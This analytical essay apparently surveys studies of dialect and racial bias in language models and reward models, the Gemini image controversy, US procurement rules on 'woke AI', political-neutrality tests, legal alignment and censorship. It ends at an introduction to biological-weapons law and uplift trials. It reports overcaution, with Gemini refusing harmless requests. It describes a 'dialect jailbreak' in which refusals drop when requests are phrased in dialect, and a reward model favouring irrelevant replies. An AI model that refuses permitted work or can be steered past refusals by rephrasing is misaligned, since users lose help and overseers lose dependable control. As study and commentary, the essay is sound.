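When Barnhart and colleagues applied DPO directly to the original Llama 3, the association scores for traits in the paired tweets shifted by an average of 0.175. The shift was only 0.053 when they followed the usual procedure and first trained the model to imitate good answers. They also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 training examples into African American English, but training on these didn't remove the bias either. Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3 came closer to treating all traits alike, but it linked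 nearly all of them more strongly to standard English.

This is weaker evidence against human feedback than it may seem. The main preference data came from Anthropic's flawed Helpful and Harmless dataset, which wasn't designed to correct dialect prejudice. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only small models, using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their results still suggest that developers can't expect general politeness training to also correct dialect prejudice.

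### Passing a direct question and failing an indirect one

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's post-training, which the study of fourteen hiring models did not do. They wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of stereotypes. One pair of prompts shows how the same model can look almost unbiased on one test and heavily biased on another.

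The direct prompt tests how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An unbiased model should agree 0% of the time. The indirect prompt gives the model the same four words to pair. An unbiased model should pair them at random, matching "black" with "revolver" about 50% of the time.

Across all the direct prompts, which also covered guilt and unpleasant traits, post-training cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, biased word pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Someone who used only one type of prompt would conclude either that post-training had removed most of the bias or that it had made the model much worse, depending on the type.

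These results are hard to interpret because "black" and "white" are also colours. Many revolvers are black, and English uses "black" in many gloomy expressions unrelated to race. When Sun and colleagues made the prompt explicitly about colours, the rate of supposedly biased pairings was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, meaning the model linked the bad things more often to White-coded names than to Black-coded ones. Similarly, most recent models in the résumé audit slightly favoured Black-coded names.

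Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text a chatbot shows to the public, but the pairings that meet it are much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

### Making a model notice race

Sun and colleagues think the colour reading causes the problem. In their account, post-training made the model suppress stereotypes when it reads a word as racial, but also made it less likely to read ambiguous words that way. When it reads such a word as a colour instead, the safeguard does not activate.

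They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with a technique called activation patching. As a model reads text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the copied numbers changed the answer:

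race-blindness score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

A positive score means the activations pushed the answer towards colour. The post-trained model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts and 0.189 on prompts explicitly about colour. With racially distinctive names it scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was clear. Before post-training, the model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous prompts, which is close to neutral.

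Sun and colleagues propose making the model more aware of race, whereas developers usually try to remove racial associations. They took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the word-pairing prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, and inserting them in late layers did little. They also trained the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial, which reduced biased pairings to 42.4%, slightly below the neutral point of 50%.

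Explicit bias fell too. Training only the small model's early layers cut its rate of biased answers to the direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training all the layers cut the rate to 0.5%, but the model failed to give a clear answer in about 17% of cases, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers were trained.

These experiments give good evidence that the model's interpretation of the two words affects how it pairs them. They don't show that race awareness would reduce prejudice against a dialect, because a tweet in African American English contains no ambiguous label for the model to reinterpret.

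### Ranking two speakers

A related experiment gives some reason for doubt. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets separately in one condition and side by side in another. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d:

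d = average difference between paired scores / standard deviation of those differences

When the models rated tweets separately, all three scored the standard English versions as more articulate, with effect sizes (d) between 0.59 and 0.69. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models compared the versions side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by about 52% on average, and most gaps also widened for the other two models. This is worrying for employers who ask a model to rank candidates, though some other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

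Naming the dialect didn't reduce bias the way naming race had in earlier studies. In the side-by-side condition, it made the gaps larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Perhaps developers had trained the models to avoid bias when a prompt mentions "Black people" but not when it names a dialect. If so, an explicit label reduces bias only when post-training has already added a safeguard for that label.

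Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give each African American English tweet the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for eight of the 12 when the model rated them side by side. Asking the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied from run to run.

Some of the measured gap may reflect formality. The researchers asked about the tweet rather than its author, and the crowdworkers who translated the tweets may have made them tidier as well as more standard. A low score for sophistication could therefore be partly a fair description of a casual tweet, but a casual style would not justify lower scores for intelligence.

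### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Dialect can also affect how well a model serves its user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

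Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, while Qwen never refused. Refusals almost disappeared when the request was in dialect, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the reduction came from leaving out the statement of identity. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the request was in African American English, and 95 times when the request was in standard English and the user stated no identity. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright policy refusals. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and may reflect confusion about an unfinished sentence as much as safety training.

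Replies to dialect users were also slightly more negative, relative to the original Wikipedia text, than replies to White users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was only 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singaporean English. Some of that negativity was useful. One reply to a dialect user said that a politician had been convicted of corruption, while users who stated a minority identity got vague references to legal trouble. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves with a language model's help, and real speakers might not write "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" to a chatbot.

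*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) provides clearer evidence of worse service. Yang gave models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, and every model family did worse on the African American English versions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a comparison of nine smaller models, accuracy was about 3.1 points lower in the dialect. Translating the problems into other languages or scrambling some of their letters lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A student who writes in the dialect could therefore get worse help with mathematics even from a model that expressed no stereotype.

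### Bias in reward models

Reward models could correct these problems or add to them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English. The models often gave those texts lower scores and favoured replies in mainstream White English even when the user had written in the dialect.

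Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. She kept the correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight models showed a significant preference, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models scored standard English higher for problems about algorithms and African American English higher for logic and planning. Yang's reasoning problems are quite different from ordinary conversation, so the two studies can both be right. Neither gives any reason to expect that reward models will reliably correct a prejudice from pretraining.

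Choosing a reward model with a better general score doesn't solve this either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, though not on dialect. In one test, each model scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending to the same passage. Among the 24 models with published results on a standard benchmark, those with better results avoided stereotypes more often for race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The positive correlations came mostly from differences between model families, so improving a particular model's benchmark score might not make it fairer.

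Averages can also hide bias. A reward model called Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical ending higher in about 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but in about 64% of the pairs about gender and only 40% of those about religion. Another, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes so strongly that it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. It did this much less often when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the passage. A chatbot trained on scores produced without that instruction might learn to avoid stereotypes by giving irrelevant replies.

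### Do association tests predict decisions?

Psychologists have argued for years about whether tests of implicit association predict what people do. The same doubt applies to language models, and none of these studies followed a model's decisions about real applicants or defendants who spoke the dialect.

Different tests of the same bias often give conflicting results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested whether reward models scored sentences about occupations higher with male or female pronouns. One model, ArmoRM-8B, scored the female version higher in about 51% of pairs, the most neutral result of the five models they studied closely. In the test with alternative endings, it favored the gender stereotype about 66% of the time, more often than the other four. An employer could honestly cite the first result as evidence that the model was fair.

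Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Redirected, Not Removed*, testing seven recent models on seven tasks and nine kinds of bias with about 45,000 prompts. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 is neutral. The researchers, who work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that models resist stereotypes when the test is obvious but reproduce them when it is indirect.

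Their results do not support that rule. In the most direct task, choosing between two people for a role or resource, every model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. In an indirect task, choosing how a story should continue, the scores were between 0.15 and 0.38, well toward the anti-stereotypical side. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.85 on the direct tasks and 0.47 on the indirect ones, the opposite of what the rule predicts. The results do show that a model's apparent bias depends heavily on the task.

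The wording of some tasks makes high scores hard to interpret. The direct task could require a one-word choice between two people, and another task included an instruction to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions". A model that responds to that instruction with a stereotype may only be following it. A model must know a stereotype to recognise it, and that knowledge doesn't by itself show that the model would use the stereotype to reject someone.

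Kumar and colleagues have better evidence that models refuse insulting associations more often than flattering ones. When a prompt asked which group fitted an insulting description, models usually answered, but they refused 13.6% of the time for race and 8.7% for caste, the hereditary hierarchy in South Asia. For flattering descriptions, they refused 3.4% and 1.0% of the time. Models were therefore more likely to refuse to link a low caste with pollution than to link a high caste with purity, although both associations express the same hierarchy.

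Caste also had a higher average stereotype score than race, 0.73 compared with 0.61. India's constitution has prohibited caste discrimination since 1950, so legal recognition evidently doesn't ensure that developers correct a bias. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on the biases that existing benchmarks measure. The evidence for this is mixed, because they count eight benchmarks for gender and one for geography, yet both scored 0.65.

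The objection is strongest against the word-pairing tests, where an ambiguous colour term can produce most of the effect. It is weaker against the dialect experiments, which use the kind of text a screening tool might read and show bias in the same direction across several models and methods. Evidence from résumés can't resolve the question, because applicants usually write résumés in standard English. A more useful test would give a hiring model the same interview answers in both dialects, with the same job requirements, and compare who advances. Until someone runs such tests on the systems employers use, the size of the effect on real decisions remains unknown.

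### Why the law mostly misses dialect

Title VII names race but not dialect. If a model rejects an applicant because of how she writes, the employer may not have known her race, and nobody may have intended to discriminate. A claim of disparate treatment would then probably fail, even if she argued that dialect was a proxy for race. The employer could show that the software had no field for race and answered direct questions about Black people without apparent prejudice. Hofmann's and Sun's results show that those answers might reveal little about the software's other behaviour.

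Disparate impact law fits better, but the usual statistics can hide the harm. Suppose a screener passes 50% of applicants who write in standard English and 30% of those who write in African American English. The second group's rate is only 0.6 of the first's. Now suppose that one in five Black applicants writes in the dialect and nobody else does. The pass rate for Black applicants as a whole is:

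0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

That rate, compared with 50% for everyone else, gives an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the four-fifths guideline. New York's bias audits would report the same reassuring figure because they don't cover dialect. Employers don't normally record how applicants speak, so a plaintiff might have to analyse the applications to find the disparity. An employer could also argue that the job requires standard English, which would be a better defence for an editing job than for a warehouse job.

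Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model represent race more strongly, but this remedy could create a legal problem. An employer accused of disparate treatment would want to show that its software ignores race, as Workday has said of its own tools. A developer might therefore avoid a technique that makes its model fairer because it would be awkward to explain in court.

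## Disputes over what counts as bias: Gemini's images and the US order on "woke AI"

Google had already put a race-conscious correction into a consumer product, and it went badly wrong. Most people agree that an employer shouldn't reject someone for her race or dialect, but they agree much less about how a model should depict people or which opinions it should treat as neutral.

### Gemini's pictures of people

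In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate images. Users soon posted pictures showing Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers and a Black woman as an American founding father. According to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, critics said the tool was biased against white people, and Elon Musk called it "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". AP could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making images of people.

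Google had been trying to fix a real fault in image generators. Studies had found that they amplify racial and gender stereotypes and, without filters, tend to draw lighter-skinned men when a user asks for a person. In 2022 the researchers who built Imagen, the model behind the feature, had warned about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and Google decided against a public demo.

Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

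Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked, but an example shows how it could fail. Suppose an image generator draws a white man nine times out of ten when a user asks for a doctor, and its developer adds an instruction to choose equally among four ethnic groups. The pictures of doctors become more varied. But if the same instruction applies to a request for German soldiers in 1943, about three quarters of the pictures will be historically wrong. Tests that covered only doctors and dog walkers would show the improvement and miss these errors.

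Hardly anyone defended Gemini's pictures of Nazi soldiers, the most famous examples, so the real disagreement is about ordinary requests. A picture of a chief executive could reflect who holds such jobs now, who lives in the country, or who the developer thinks should hold them. American employment law doesn't help settle the choice, because it governs hiring, not image generation.

Quartz reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to employees. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, attempts by testers to provoke failures, and "clear product principles". It rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors, but doesn't explain how Gemini will decide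 whom to draw when the user doesn't specify.

### From a bad product to a federal order

On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after the episode, President Trump signed an order that used it to justify a purchasing rule. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, but doesn't name Gemini. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

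The order blames diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines very broadly. The definition covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Almost everyone agrees that distorting facts is a fault, and discrimination is often already illegal, but the order's list of concepts is much more contentious. One of them, unconscious bias, is close to what Hofmann and colleagues measured when they found that models associated a Black dialect with laziness. A developer who corrected that prejudice could say they were preventing discrimination, while a hostile official could say they were building unconscious bias theory into the model. Presidents Biden and Trump both said they were fighting bias, but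 Brookings, a think tank, contrasts Trump's order with Biden's policy, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, especially in the government's own use of AI.

Federal agencies may now buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI, and that developers don't intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications or its test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

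### What agencies have to ask for

The White House budget office issued its guidance three weeks after the 120-day deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, help for users, and a way to report bad output. For sensitive uses, agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the types of output that filters block. They should avoid demanding a model's parameters.

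Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In restating the neutrality principle, Vought also left out the words "such as DEI".

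*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the guidance as fairly limited because it bans no particular model and only requires information. That reading seems a little too relaxed, since Vought also told agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation.

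Individual agencies can write stricter terms. The model clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias and to repeat their checks every year. If a contractor doesn't fix a serious failure in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend use of particular functions. The clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

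Trump's order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, which resembles the rule against disparate treatment. Under the Energy Department's broader clause, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", and contractors must correct systematic bias whatever its cause. This is much closer to disparate impact, the theory that the same administration had told agencies to stop enforcing for race and sex.

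The clause is also impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because a truthful answer about whether vaccines cause autism puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage. The department requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't explain which takes priority when they conflict.

### How the industry responded

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted its own contract rules that would require vendors to show that they comply and to submit to government testing. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the draft would be hard to implement, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that draws on American newspapers. The alliance said that the draft's standards are vague and that nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy because language models give probabilistic answers.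 It asked that vendors be required to make "commercially reasonable efforts" instead.

The objection is reasonable, even though the industry would benefit from weaker duties. A vendor can promise to run a test and fix what it finds, but it can't sensibly promise that no answer among millions will favour a viewpoint, particularly if the customer decides afterwards what counts as favouring one.

"Woke" has also become a label used in disputes that have little to do with biased answers. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, 商傳媒 reported. He ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon listed the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer regarded the company as a threat to national security.

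The government was still implementing the order in late 2026. Harper (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders a memo on carrying out the two principles.

### Measuring political even-handedness

Vought's guidance and the Energy Department's clause both mention prompt pairs. A tester asks a model for one essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then compares how willingly and how well the model argued each side. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The company rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

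OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, and looked for faults such as a model presenting a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed political bias. That figure covers all use of ChatGPT, most of which isn't about politics, so it is a poor guide to how often answers to political questions are biased.

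A *Washington Post* analysis gave a very different impression of newer models. According to 商傳媒, the newspaper tested leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never only a right-leaning view.

These results wouldn't necessarily conflict even if the tests had used the same models. A model can argue equally well for either side when asked and still favor one side in its own answers. Prompt pairs test how well it argues for each side, while the newspaper seems to have tested something closer to which side it favors. A company that wants a reassuring number can therefore choose prompt pairs, while a critic can choose the other kind of test.

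A test of direct answers also depends on the list of issues and on who labels the answers. If the list included whether humans are warming the climate, an accurate answer might count as left-leaning, and a model could improve its score by becoming less accurate. Prompt pairs have a similar weakness, because two equally bad essays would count as even-handed. In Anthropic's test, the main grader was one of the company's own models, which might miss a slant it shared.

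What counts as politically neutral also varies by country. Support for publicly funded healthcare is ordinary among British conservatives but would count as left-wing in much of American politics. Ball and Hackemann (2026) complain in *Position*, a paper about the misuse of alignment, that existing tests of political bias usually stay within one country, cover few topics or measure only left against right. They also want tests to detect authoritarian leanings. None of the published numbers can show that a model is neutral, though a large gap in how it handles two sides of the same request, like Llama 4's, is decent evidence that it isn't.

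### Taking the standard from law

Neither a company's engineers nor a president's appointees have an obvious right to settle these questions for everyone else. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers take more of their standards from law. A model would follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same task, even if those rules don't legally apply to software. For example, an assistant writing an advertisement would avoid fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect copyright.

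Their argument is mainly about legitimacy. Companies write their models' rules with little public input, whereas democratic legislatures debate laws in public and can amend them. Courts also test laws against real disputes and give reasons for their decisions. The resulting law is far more detailed than a company's instruction to "uphold fairness" followed by a few examples.

Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for a safe and ethical system. The Gemini case shows how low that bound can be. No American law required Google to vary the people in its pictures or forbade it to do so, so a model that complied with every statute could have produced the same images of Nazi soldiers.

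Laws also conflict. A developer could follow the law where the user is, where the company or its servers are, or where the people affected live. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could use location data and regularly updated legal databases to work out which rules apply. That may help with copyright, but it doesn't resolve political conflicts between governments. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors about any change they made to comply with regulations from a government other than the US federal government, so a company that adjusted a model to satisfy European or Californian rules might have to explain the change to a US agency.

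Unjust laws are a more serious difficulty. Kolt and colleagues say firmly that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. A system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, but strict obedience could also do harm, for example if a self-driving car kept to the speed limit in a medical emergency. They suggest international human rights as one possible standard for such cases.

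This reply is reasonable, but it returns to companies some of the power the proposal was meant to take away, since in practice the developer would often have to decide when a national law violates human rights. A rule against racial discrimination also doesn't settle these disputes, because Trump's order treats diversity corrections as discrimination, while their supporters see them as a remedy for it.

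The argument from legitimacy is also stronger for some laws than for others. Congress debated and passed the Civil Rights Act, while the "woke AI" order was signed by one president and can be revoked by the next. A developer that retrained its models after each election would be following the law, but users might reasonably wonder why the answers had changed.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) borrows the methods of judges as well as the content of law. A judge looks for patterns in earlier cases, and a model draws on patterns in its training data. When several answers fit the past equally well, a judge turns to considerations such as justice and policy, and alignment has to supply something similar for a model. Caputo compares Constitutional AI with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law in light of principles. Caputo also compares a newer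 method, which gives models a collection of decided cases, with Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy.

Gemini is a good argument for combining principles with cases. "Show a range of people" is a sensible principle, but its limits become clear only in specific cases, such as football players, a Black teacher or a soldier in 1943. Google's apology includes several such cases, which would have been more useful before the launch. The comparison with judges is weaker on accountability, because a judge publishes reasons and the loser can usually appeal. Kolt and colleagues also concede that AI systems can't yet make the complex value judgments that reasoning from precedent requires.

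### The same methods in a censor's hands

In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid output that harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who improve alignment methods unintentionally improve a censor's tools too, because the methods work regardless of whose values the developer chooses.

China's regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The technique is the same refusal training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably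 because a filter had caught it.

Societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, so Ball and Hackemann set two tests for misuse. One is whether an intervention violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression. The other is whether it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it.

The argument holds well for China, whose rules plainly fail the human rights test. Governments can censor without alignment, as China does when it blocks Western models, but a government that could only block models would have to choose between useful chatbots and political control. Alignment lets a government have both, at least for users who don't know how to get around the refusals.

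Some of the evidence points to training data as another cause. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censors have already filtered the text available for training. This happens without anyone aligning the models to censor, and better alignment might correct it.

Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok's claims about "white genocide" as a case of deliberate political alignment by its owner. xAI blamed an unauthorised employee, and nobody has publicly proved that Musk ordered the change. The episode still shows how quickly someone with access to a system prompt can change what millions of people read.

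American pressure over diversity is harder to judge. Trump's order is public, applies only to government purchases and lets vendors comply partly by disclosure, so it is very different from Chinese censorship. Ball and Hackemann accept that the US constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship on models. But they point out that a developer may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users, because separate versions are expensive. A vendor that faces vague standards and could lose federal contracts has a similar reason to make its public chatbot avoid the subject of systemic racism.

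Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change from the answers alone. When AP tested Gemini in February 2024, the chatbot declined to make images of the George Floyd protests, the Arab Spring or Tiananmen Square. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square because the government demands it. Google's refusals apparently came from excessive caution, but users still didn't get the picture they wanted. Ball and Hackemann therefore want developers to disclose their policies and training data, at least to independent auditors, and want enough competing models for people to compare answers. They want alignment research to continue, since models without safeguards would be dangerous too.

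### What developers' written codes do about contested values

Trump's order allows vendors to disclose a model's specifications as evidence of compliance, which gives the companies' own rulebooks a new use. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rulebook, the Model Spec, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that a model should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

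This approach leaves many contested choices to the user. Someone who asks for a partisan speech can get one, which fits the order's exception for judgments that users request. The approach helps less when a user asks a plain question about abortion or immigration without stating a preference, because the model still has to choose the facts, the wording and the sequence of arguments. OpenAI now relies more on the model's judgment in cases its instructions don't cover, so readers of the document may find it harder to predict the answer.

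Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about politics. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with very different convictions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Anthropic also warns against false balance and wants Claude to state well-established facts plainly, even when they are unwelcome.

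The first version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Kolt and colleagues note that the new one no longer incorporates it. Anthropic has thus moved away from the kind of outside standard that Kolt and colleagues, like Ball and Hackemann, would use to judge whether a law is bad. But the old list of principles gave little guidance on what to do when they conflicted, and the new document tries to provide it.

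Customers may give these documents more weight than the evidence justifies. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company described its method as aligned with human values. They say nobody had independently evaluated that method.

A rule to be balanced on contested questions and plain about established facts also requires someone to decide which questions are contested. Psychologists study unconscious bias, for example, while Trump's order treats it as an ideological concept. Claude could follow its constitution carefully and still have to take a side between these two views.

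## Biological weapons knowledge: what law forbade and what trials measured

Governments disagree about diversity and unconscious bias, but almost all have formally renounced biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

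That test depends on purpose, so the same flask of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in the hands of someone planning an attack. The treaty also encourages members to share biological knowledge for peaceful uses. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

### Why the law left published knowledge alone

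Countries also passed their own criminal laws. In 1990 the United States made it a crime to make or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Congress began regulating transfers of the most dangerous pathogens in 1996. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to laboratories that keep such pathogens. These laws cover what people do and what pathogens they keep, but don't restrict reading a microbiology textbook.

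In the best-known American attempt to suppress weapons knowledge, the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979 to stop it printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government could still object because the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. A federal judge blocked publication, but about six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared. American law does not automatically make biological knowledge secret in this way.

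A 1999 statute comes closer to covering what a chatbot might do. It forbids teaching anyone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, if the teacher or distributor intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry lecturer or encyclopaedia publisher faces no risk under this law, and an AI company probably faces little. A language model has no intent that a court would recognise, and its developer usually doesn't know who is asking or why. Claims of intentional discrimination face a similar difficulty when software rejects a job applicant.

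In 2011, biologists disagreed over whether to publish two studies of H5N1 bird flu in full. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details because its members feared that someone could copy the work. Other scientists replied that health officials needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.

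The board could not stop publication, and in March 2012 it changed its mind after reading revised manuscripts. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full within months. The Dutch government, which had more power, made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, as it would for controlled equipment. It then granted the licence.

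Laws mostly punished intent and controlled materials, for practical reasons as well as out of respect for free speech. Inspectors can count vials of a pathogen, but they can't recall a journal article once it is published. The people who most need to read about a pathogen are usually trying to treat or prevent the disease. Governments could also assume that reading alone left someone far from able to make a weapon, because even a person who had read every paper on a virus would lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice.

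A language model could weaken that last assumption. Unlike a paper, it can answer follow-up questions, explain why a step failed and suggest what to try next. Researchers have run experiments to test whether this makes an unskilled person much more capable.

### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet. A chatbot that repeats a Wikipedia article may provide dangerous knowledge, but it provides hardly any uplift. In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and ideally the judges don't know who had AI.

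Researchers then compare the groups with one of two ratios:

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

odds ratio = odds of success with AI / odds of success without AI, where odds = success rate / (1 − success rate)

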